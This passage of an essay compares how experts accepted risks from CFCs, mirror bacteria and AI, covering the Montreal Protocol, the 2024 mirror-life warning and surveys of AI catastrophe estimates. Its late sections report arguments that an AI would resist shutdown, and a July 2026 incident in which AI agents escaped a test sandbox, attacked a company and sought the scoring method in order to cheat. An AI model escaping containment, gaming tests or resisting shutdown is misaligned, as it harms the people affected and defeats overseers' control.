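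DuPont, the largest CFC producer, changed its position in stages. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they were dangerous. Around 1980 it helped to found an industry group that opposed further regulation, and it largely stopped looking for substitutes. In September 1986 both the group and DuPont announced their support for international limits. An environmental group had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1984, and the settlement required the agency to decide on CFC rules by late 1987. If DuPont expected rules at home, it had good reason to want its foreign competitors to face them too.

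This change helped the negotiations in their last year, but diplomats had been at work since 1982. DuPont decided to leave the business only after the treaty. In early March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three US senators to stop producing CFCs, saying that the evidence did not justify it. Less than three weeks later, after the international panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop. Few organisations have reversed themselves so fast on a scientific finding, though DuPont also had commercial reasons.

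The American ban, the opening of the talks, the Vienna Convention and the 1987 target all came before Farman's paper on the Antarctic ozone hole, so the treaty could not have originated with the hole, as many people believe it did. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later insisted that the hole had not driven the negotiations, since nobody yet knew its cause. Delegates worked from forecasts of gradual worldwide ozone loss.

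Benedick's account is probably right about the formal talks but too strong about their outcome. In March 1985 governments could not agree on any limit at all, and 30 months later they agreed to cut CFCs by half. The forecasts had not become nearly alarming enough to explain that change. Even a delegate who saw only a one in three chance that CFCs had caused the hole had to take seriously a danger that the models had not predicted at all. The hole was therefore an unusual triggering incident, because it supplied new evidence as well as drawing attention. The chronology suggests that the treaty began as a precaution and became much stronger after the shock of the hole's discovery.

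IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) calls the episode a spectacular application of that principle, under which governments act against serious harm before they have proof. Mégie (2006) agrees that governments adopted strict rules under great uncertainty, but argues that stricter rules, adopted earlier, would have prevented the problem or shortened it at a modest extra cost. Thirteen years was fast for a worldwide treaty but too slow to prevent the damage, since the hole had already been growing for several years by 1987.

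### Tightening the limits without a new treaty

The 1987 protocol would not have saved the ozone layer by itself. The eventual concentration of such a long-lived gas is proportional to its rate of emission. If constant production leads to 10 to 30 times the level of the early 1970s, halving production still leads to 5 to 15 times that level.

But the negotiators had written an *adjustable measure*, a rule designed to be tightened or loosened as evidence comes in. Panels of scientists and engineers must review the evidence at least every four years, and the parties can then change the timetable for any substance already on the list. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it also meets a second test (originally, that the countries in the majority accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption). An adjustment binds every party, including those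 that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, without any parliament having to ratify it. Adding a new substance takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

In London in June 1990, the parties used the adjustment procedure to replace the 50% cut in the original CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and the amendment procedure to add other CFCs and two chlorine-containing solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. They also set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer countries' costs of giving up the chemicals. China and India, which had stayed out of the original protocol, joined after the parties agreed on the fund. In 1992 the parties brought the phase-out of CFCs in developed countries forward to 1996.

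By the London meeting, the case for stricter controls was much stronger than it had been in Montreal. In March 1989, European ministers had accepted the need for a complete phase-out. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, welcomed their decision but thought that the world had reached it "by good fortune rather than good judgement". He had a point, since the hole appeared where his team happened to have decades of measurements for comparison. Without the adjustment procedure, governments would have had to negotiate and ratify a second treaty before acting on the discovery, while CFCs went on accumulating.

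The system still works this way. The parties have since extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that do not deplete ozone but do warm the climate. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) says continuous monitoring has supported the successive changes. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, just over half of it new money. According to the Ozone Secretariat, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

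### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000, 13 years after the treaty. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP sponsor a scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies stayed in place, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive summary of the next edition has appeared, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

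The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. Scientists at NOAA and NASA attribute its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, and calculate that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

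The ozone layer may take longer to recover fully than expected. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s. According to new research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), spacecraft debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals used as factory raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade.

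## Mirror life: researchers who turned against their own project

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, argued that nobody should try because such bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants all over the world. Mirror bacteria do not exist, and nobody yet knows how to make one. CFCs, by contrast, were already in spray cans and refrigerators when chemists worked out what they would do to the ozone layer.

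### Why natural defences might fail

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Evolution works in small steps and could not make that change, so a mirror bacterium could only come from a laboratory.

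Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through tiny breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system detects and kills them. It recognises them largely by the shape of their molecules. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that mirror bacteria would probably evade much of this system, because their molecules have the reverse shape. The body might also struggle to make antibodies against them, because in experiments mirror proteins resisted being cut up, which is normally the first step. An undetected infection could grow until it killed the host. Animals and plants seem to have similar weaknesses, so one mirror bacterium might infect an unusually wide range of species.

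The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, which would limit their growth, but Adamala and colleagues think the bacteria could still find enough nutrients that have no handedness.

Some of these steps are more certain than others. In Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, one of the 38, called the resistance to viruses "absolutely 100 percent sure" but only predicted the escape from immune systems.

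### From a funding proposal to a warning

The first warning came in 1992, long before anyone tried to build a mirror cell. After a team made the first mirror protein, chemists at Purdue University pointed out that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. According to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), biologists did not seriously consider the threat, because such an organism seemed a remote prospect.

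In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to propose bold projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was in the room. The foundation then funded a group to design and build mirror cells. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (Asimov Press) gives the amount as $3 million, while *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) gives it as $4 million. Public funders in China and Europe supported similar work.

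That same year Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with global catastrophes, began paying the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biological risks, including mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman couldn't find a mistake. Neither could the ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he consulted, though something in the argument was new to each of them.

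In late 2023 and early 2024, a larger group treated the danger as a hypothesis and tried to refute it. Zimmer (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Open Philanthropy's biosecurity experts brought the researchers together. The group included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant. She gave up her work on mirror cells in 2023, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. Glass heard the case in early 2024. He first thought it couldn't be real, and felt ill as he worked through the arguments. The immunologist Timothy Hand was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he looked at the sensors that must detect an invader before the body makes antibodies.

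By Ornes's account, the researchers were persuaded by putting together facts that chemists, cell builders and immunologists had known separately, not by a new experiment. Glass says that the chemists had not realised how much progress the cell builders had made, and biologists had not realised how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become.

If the 1992 remark counts as the early warning, the recognition lag is about 32 years, the same as for asbestosis. But the Purdue chemists made the point only briefly, and nobody published a thorough analysis until December 2024, by which time the 38 scientists had made up their minds. The two years and ten months between Esvelt's dinner with Relman and publication are a better measure of how quickly the risk was accepted. That is no faster than the acceptance of nuclear winter's basic mechanism. Unusually, some of these researchers gave up a goal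 of their own, and several changed their minds within months of hearing the argument.

### A firm recommendation and an uncertain risk

The *Science* article appeared on 12 December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. Myers wrote in *Scientists Call for Halt to Creation of Mirror Bacteria* that the report had 24 authors. The article's 38 signatories worked in nine countries, according to the list in WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Their fields included synthetic biology, human, animal and plant immunology, ecology, evolution and biosecurity.

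Adamala and colleagues gave no probability of catastrophe. They wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, and that most of them had been sceptical at first. Michael Kay, a biochemist who had also once hoped to help create mirror life, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was too little information for a definitive estimate.

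Much of the case rested on the group's failure to find a flaw in it. As with the asbestos studies that found no harm, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. Suppose the reviewers had an 80% chance of refuting the hypothesis if it was false and no chance if it was true. Their failure to refute it would then have a likelihood ratio of 5, raising the hypothesis's probability from 5% to 21%. If they had only a 50% chance of refuting a false hypothesis, the ratio would be 2 and the probability would rise from 5% to just under 10%. The 50% figure may be closer to the truth, because nobody can put a mirror bacterium into an animal and watch what happens. Scientists who stayed unconvinced also had no reason to sign, so the 38 signatures don't show what the whole field thought.

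Adamala and colleagues were much firmer about what to do than about how large the risk was. They recommended that no one be allowed to try to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They thought laboratory safeguards would not be enough, since people make mistakes, bacteria evolve, and others could remove the safeguards on purpose. They asked for no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs, and thought chemists could produce those molecules without a living mirror cell. If they are right that mirror bacteria themselves have little use, someone who puts the risk at 1% has almost as good a reason to oppose making them as someone who puts it at 50%.

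### The critics' case

Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. British experts took a similar view at a meeting in January 2025, recorded in the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025). They noted that nobody understands how to get from biological molecules to a cell that copies itself, even with ordinary handedness, and there was some agreement that mirror cells were "at least decades away". Two of the 38 signatories were at that meeting. The 2024 article had said at least a decade, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. These estimates are not far apart. Doubts about feasibility are a good argument against hurry, but they don't support allowing the attempt, since a ban on something impossible would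 give up very little.

The doubts about the danger itself are more serious. The British experts pointed out that reversed molecules might also make a bacterium less able to cause disease, for instance by stopping it from invading cells, and that nobody knows how far this would offset its ability to escape the immune system. Other scientists note that certain sugars on the surfaces of cells, including germs, already occur in both forms, and that immune systems recognise both. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror organisms were about number 382 on his list of threats to the human race, and he isn't sure they would be a threat even if someone made them.

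Those who fear mirror life reply that a bacterium could kill without invading cells, by growing in the spaces between them. The British experts accepted that even a little growth might do harm. They also thought some existing antibiotics would work, but early computer simulations from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggest that few would. In any case, nobody could treat a whole ecosystem with antibiotics. Esvelt says that no one has seriously tried to refute the hypothesis. That seems too dismissive, given how little anyone knows about the immune response.

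Researchers could settle part of this without creating any living thing, by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland that the immune question "shouldn't be hard to check" with a laboratory and some money. His centre has listed low-risk experiments and is offering grants for them. Reliable results could raise or lower estimates within months. But more than a year after the warning, Fady was still calling the immune question the next big thing to check.

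The critics also fear losing useful research. The British experts said that chemists cannot yet make some promising mirror drugs in quantity, and that a total ban on mirror research would leave Britain less able to manage the risks. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the cell part that builds proteins. Adamala would stop there, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to go ahead, because such ribosomes might make medicines more efficiently, and he sees a wide gap between them and a living cell. Fady would prefer that nobody make them but could accept their use outside cells, if no one ever took the next step.

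At a workshop in September 2025, recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one speaker thought it premature to choose measures to reduce the risk, and another said significant evidence was lacking. Ellington has doubts about the danger but suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. He and Adamala disagree much more about the probability of disaster than about where to be careful.

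### Statements, funders and a footnote

Some of the signatories helped found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that has paid for much of the later discussion. It requested the National Academies' workshop and helped fund a meeting of more than 125 people, organised by two American universities and described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). The Institut Pasteur in Paris held a conference in June 2025, and the National University of Singapore held another in September 2026. The nonprofit's money comes partly from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, so these meetings are not fully independent of the people who raised the alarm, although the critics did get a hearing.

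| Date | Who acted | Position | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Signatories at the Spirit of Asilomar conference | No mirror life unless research convincingly shows it is not a severe risk | Nobody |
| October 2025 | UKRI, the British research funder | Lists mirror biology as research open to misuse | Guidance for its researchers |
| November 2025 | Renaissance Philanthropy | Will not fund work towards mirror organisms | Its own grants |
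| By February 2026 | UNESCO's bioethics committee | Precautionary global moratorium | Nobody |
| March 2026 | UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers | International guardrails well before mirror life is possible | Nobody |
| July 2026 | US government | No federal money for creating mirror organisms | Recipients of federal research money |

The American rule came less than 20 months after the *Science* article. An institution that breaks the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) can lose its current federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years. Privately funded work remains legal, and the policy notes that stopping it would take further legislation. Universities with federal grants must still report such work to the government every year.

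The policy would have existed without the scientists' warning. President Trump had ordered the policy in 2025 because of fears about experiments that make ordinary germs more dangerous, which had grown since the COVID-19 pandemic. It mentions mirror organisms only in a footnote, which may be there because the scientists had briefed the White House and American funding agencies before publishing their warning. No government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), and scientists were still divided over whether to ban it now.

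*Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found that awareness remained limited outside specialist communities. Researchers turned against the project anyway, whereas millions of Americans heard about nuclear winter and the war plans stayed the same.

### What had changed since 2019

Researchers could stop quickly and easily because the field was small, sold no product and was at least a decade from building a mirror cell. Those conditions can't explain why they wanted to stop, because they were equally true in 2019, when similar researchers, including some of the same people, were asking for money to build mirror cells.

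By 2024, chemists had made mirror enzymes that could copy mirror genes into RNA, so a mirror organism seemed more plausible. More importantly, a funder had paid someone to look for the danger, and he and Relman took the question to immunologists and ecologists. Nobody had made a similar effort to investigate the danger to asbestos workers between 1898 and the late 1920s.

Belonging to the field they were warning about also helped Adamala and Glass. Many fossil specialists could treat the Alvarez team as outsiders who didn't understand dinosaurs, but critics couldn't dismiss Adamala that way because she worked on synthetic cells herself. The group also argued mostly in private and published only when it had a long technical report, whereas Sagan went to a Sunday supplement first. The drawback was that scientists outside the group could not check the reasoning until it was nearly finished.

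These researchers gave up fairly little by stopping. They lost an exciting goal and perhaps some grants, but they could go on building ordinary synthetic cells. Adamala has said that virtually everyone in the small community interested in mirror cells agreed to stop, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. No company lost sales, and no army lost a weapon. The case is therefore poor evidence of how experts behave when their employers have a great deal to lose, as AI companies do when their staff warn about their own work.

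Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warn that someone might still try to create mirror life, either because they reject the scientists' concerns or because they believe it would make a controllable weapon. They also doubt that governments could tighten the rules step by step, as they did for CFCs, because there may be few reliable warning signs before the first organism exists, and by then it could be too late to contain it. They want the United States to start with China, whose laboratories are among the leaders in mirror-molecule research, and to work on treaties and legislation at the same time because both take years.

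## How specialists' estimates of AI catastrophe have moved

The scientists who warned about mirror life gave no probability of disaster. AI researchers have given probabilities for years, often in answer to the same question, so their changes of mind are easier to follow than those of the doctors or the geologists. They consider several dangers. When forecasters explained how AI might kill a tenth of humanity, they mentioned engineered germs, autonomous weapons, a nuclear conflict that AI escalates, and a system that escapes control and attacks people, according to Insider.gr's summary of a Bloomberg article.

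### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts when computers would reach "high-level machine intelligence", roughly the human level. The median respondent gave it an even chance by about 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. They wanted to find out how opinion was distributed, because some people saw great danger in such machines while others dismissed the subject as science fiction.

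AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run much the same survey four times since 2016. In the first two rounds it wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It later drew on six venues. Respondents estimate the year by which machines will have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the combined answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The forecast barely moved in six years and then came 12 years closer in little more than one, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Müller and Bostrom's result doesn't belong in this series, because different people answered a differently worded question. Including it would wrongly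 suggest that experts lost confidence around 2016.

The last two rounds of the AI Impacts survey give the clearest comparison of estimates of the danger itself. AI Impacts asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity. The question set no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023, from 1,321 people. In December 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%.

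The median doubled while the mean rose by about two points, most likely because people answer in round numbers. If many of them say 5% and many say 10%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half answer 10% or more. AI Impacts noted at the time that between a third and a half of participants in 2023 gave 10% or more, depending on the question. In 2024, with three versions of the question pooled, 51% did. Researchers had become more worried, but by less than the doubled median suggests.

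AI Impacts sent the 2024 survey to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and could use 1,580 of them. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues the names came from. The results came out in September 2026, 21 months after people had answered. Until then, the most recent opinions available from the series were from 2023.

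A quarter of the respondents put the risk at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. That goes a little too far, since about half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome they could have called impossible. The disagreement resembles the one over nuclear winter, where most scientists came to accept the mechanism but never agreed on the size of the effect. The recognition lag for AI therefore has no natural end date, because it depends on how high an estimate counts as acceptance. By the end of 2024, a bare majority of these researchers had accepted the risk if the threshold is 10%, but only about a quarter had if it is 25%.

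Small changes in a question's wording can shift the answers more than years of news. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the forecast date for a 50% chance moved from 2042 to 2098, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap. Wording also affects how much people seem to worry. Portfolio reports that 83% of the 2024 respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in false information made by AI, while 46% saw it in powerful AI with badly set goals. When another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, though a person can think an event 10% likely and still worry more about something else.

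### Superforecasters and experts, 2022 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by a set date, using the usual 10% threshold. It asked this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, or specialists in AI or another danger. In May and June 2026, the institute put a similar question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys about once a month.

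| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts on the panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The 2022 figures come from Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts' 2026 figures come from the institute's post *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The superforecasters' 2026 figures come from Insider.gr and are less certain.

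The bottom two rows don't show that experts have become less worried, because the fall from 12% to 5% may come entirely from the change in who answered. The 2022 figures are medians of 30 AI specialists, while the LEAP panel is much larger and more mixed. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes an earlier round with 277 experts, more than half of whom were economists (60) or worked at policy think tanks (97).

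The superforecasters are a better comparison, though the institute may not have surveyed the same people both times. Their estimates for 2050 and 2100 hardly changed, but their estimate for 2030 rose tenfold. Because the 2022 forecast covered just over eight years and the 2026 forecast only about four and a half, the estimated risk per year rose about 18-fold.

In the 2026 round, experts' estimates depended on how fast AI progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute described a slow future, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow future and 10% in the rapid one. Experts who answer this way have said in advance how they will revise their estimates.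 If AI progress turns out to be rapid, their 5% should rise gradually to about 10% as the evidence builds up before 2030.

Experts give much higher estimates when catastrophe is defined more broadly. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of harm from AI in late 2025. The study counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030. The LEAP experts' 0.3% by 2030 is compatible with this, since it was for the death of a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 times the million deaths in this study's definition.

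### Progress that outran the forecasts

In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters how much AI would matter to society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. It repeated the question in April and May 2026. Of the 264 people who answered both times, 74% changed their answer by a point or less, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

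Credit cards and electricity are only one point apart on this scale, so a shift "within one point" can be a substantial change of mind. Among superforecasters, the most common answer moved from the credit-card level to the electricity level. The question was also about importance, good or bad, so a person could raise her answer without becoming more afraid. Still, the panel as a whole moved modestly during nine months in which AI progress kept exceeding the panel's forecasts.

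In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although that percentage is rough because the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older tests.

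Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd, who sits on the forecasting panel, expected more progress than most of its members, but he predicted that AI would score 32% on a test of advanced mathematics by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% in September. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Most forecasters did correctly expect little effect on economic output or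 employment so far.

### Attempts to change minds by argument

The 2022 tournament tested persuasion as well as forecasting. Participants worked in teams, explained their reasoning in writing, and could win prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would fight back or refuse to give AI control of vital systems. Those who were worried replied that an AI might improve itself until it found a way, that it would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and that it might need to succeed only once. After months of debate, the two groups had not converged.

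Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 in time to reward the most accurate forecasters, so the institute also asked people to predict each other's forecasts and rewarded those who did so accurately. The people who were best at this gave lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had talked to each other a great deal, and that this may have little to do with the ability to predict future events.

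The institute then tried a more intensive version, which *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes. It brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks in April and May 2023 they read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

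Over eighty hours of discussion, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that their changes had nothing to do with the arguments. The sceptics' change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 208.

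Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were close on the chance that AI would do humanity severe harm of some kind within a thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

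According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what happened to large animals after humans arrived. The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Another good crux was whether their own colleagues would change their minds. When people wait for each other like this, they can all keep their views for a long time, even if each of them would change readily.

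A much shorter attempt had a larger effect on a different audience. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin of the physics department then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of some 180 people present, 89 estimated the chance of extinction or something similar both before and after the event, choosing from seven ranges and assuming that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded.

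The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, although 61% of the 89 people did not change their answer. Kestin and Soares found that familiarity with the subject made a large difference. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

The experts responded roughly as consistency requires, because someone who already knows an argument learns nothing from hearing it again. The newcomers' response is harder to interpret, because they may have learned something or may have given the answer that seemed expected. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their starting estimate of 50% was ten times the median of the researchers surveyed in 2023. Soares also helped to write the study of his own talk. The study is decent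 evidence that an hour can change what a newcomer says, but it doesn't support the idea that an hour, or even 80 hours, will change a specialist's mind.

### Is the superforecasters' estimate sound or slow?

By the *p*/*q* bound, a consistent forecaster whose estimate is *p* can give at most a *p*/*q* chance that it will ever reach a higher value *q*. The median superforecaster's estimate was 2.13% in 2022, so the bound allowed up to an 89% chance of its reaching 2.4%, as it did, and up to a 21% chance of its reaching 10%. The change in the median estimate for 2030 was more surprising. It rose from 0.01% to 0.1% in four years, and the bound allowed at most a 10% chance of its ever rising that far. One such surprise proves little, particularly as a group's median need not behave like one person's estimate, and people who write 0.01% may mean only "practically zero".

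There is a good case that forecasters were right to keep their estimate for 2100 steady. A forecaster who in 2022 already expected powerful AI to arrive this century had no reason to become more frightened merely because it was arriving. Becoming more frightened for that reason is the mistake Carlsmith found in himself. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had doubted that such systems would want to kill everyone, or could, and a high score in mathematics is little evidence of either. They had said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their estimates, so it was reasonable for them not to respond to mathematics scores.

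The argument that superforecasters are updating their estimate too slowly starts from their own numbers. After the 2022 tournament, 78 of them gave a median estimate of 0.225% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070, their median was 1%. The overall risk must be at least the risk given AGI multiplied by the chance of AGI. For the two estimates to be consistent, the chance of AGI by 2070 can therefore be at most 0.225/1, or about 23%.

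By spring 2026, superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most of the LEAP panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, they gave even odds that it would be by 2047, which implies about a 40% chance of agreement by then. If they still put the risk of extinction given AGI at 1%, their overall estimate of extinction should have risen to at least 0.4%, nearly double what it was. Their estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 rose by only about an eighth.

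The calculation is rough. The 2026 definition of AGI covers only non-physical work and is easier to meet, multiplying medians gives only an approximate result, and extinction is a narrower outcome than catastrophe. Superforecasters may also have become more confident that people can control such systems. But they had been surprised by how fast AI was improving, they had said beforehand that earlier AGI would make them more worried, and the long-range estimate hardly moved. On balance, the view that they were slow to update looks somewhat better supported.

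It doesn't follow that the true risk is higher than 2.4%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that no validated model or method supports any of these numbers, and that giving a vague fear a number makes it look better founded than it is. They think forecasting works well enough on other questions, and Narayanan advises the LEAP project. Their objection applies most strongly to treating 2.4% or 10% as a measurement. It applies less to comparing a group's answers with its earlier ones, because an inconsistency between them needs explaining whatever the true risk is.

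### New evidence since June 2026

The panel finished its forecasts on 10 June. In July, agents built by OpenAI broke out of an isolated environment during a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The incident, which METR and one other group investigated, was the general kind of real-world demonstration that the sceptics had asked for, though it didn't quite match the crux of 2023, which concerned copying and avoiding shutdown.

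The surveys taken since then are small and do not repeat the earlier questions. From 1 to 9 October, Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether an AI that can improve itself might pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible. These ratings cannot be read as probabilities. Nearly four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes what is probably the same survey and says that more than half favoured slowing down or stopping. In December 2024, 34% of the AI Impacts respondents preferred a slower pace, but the two samples are too different to show a trend.

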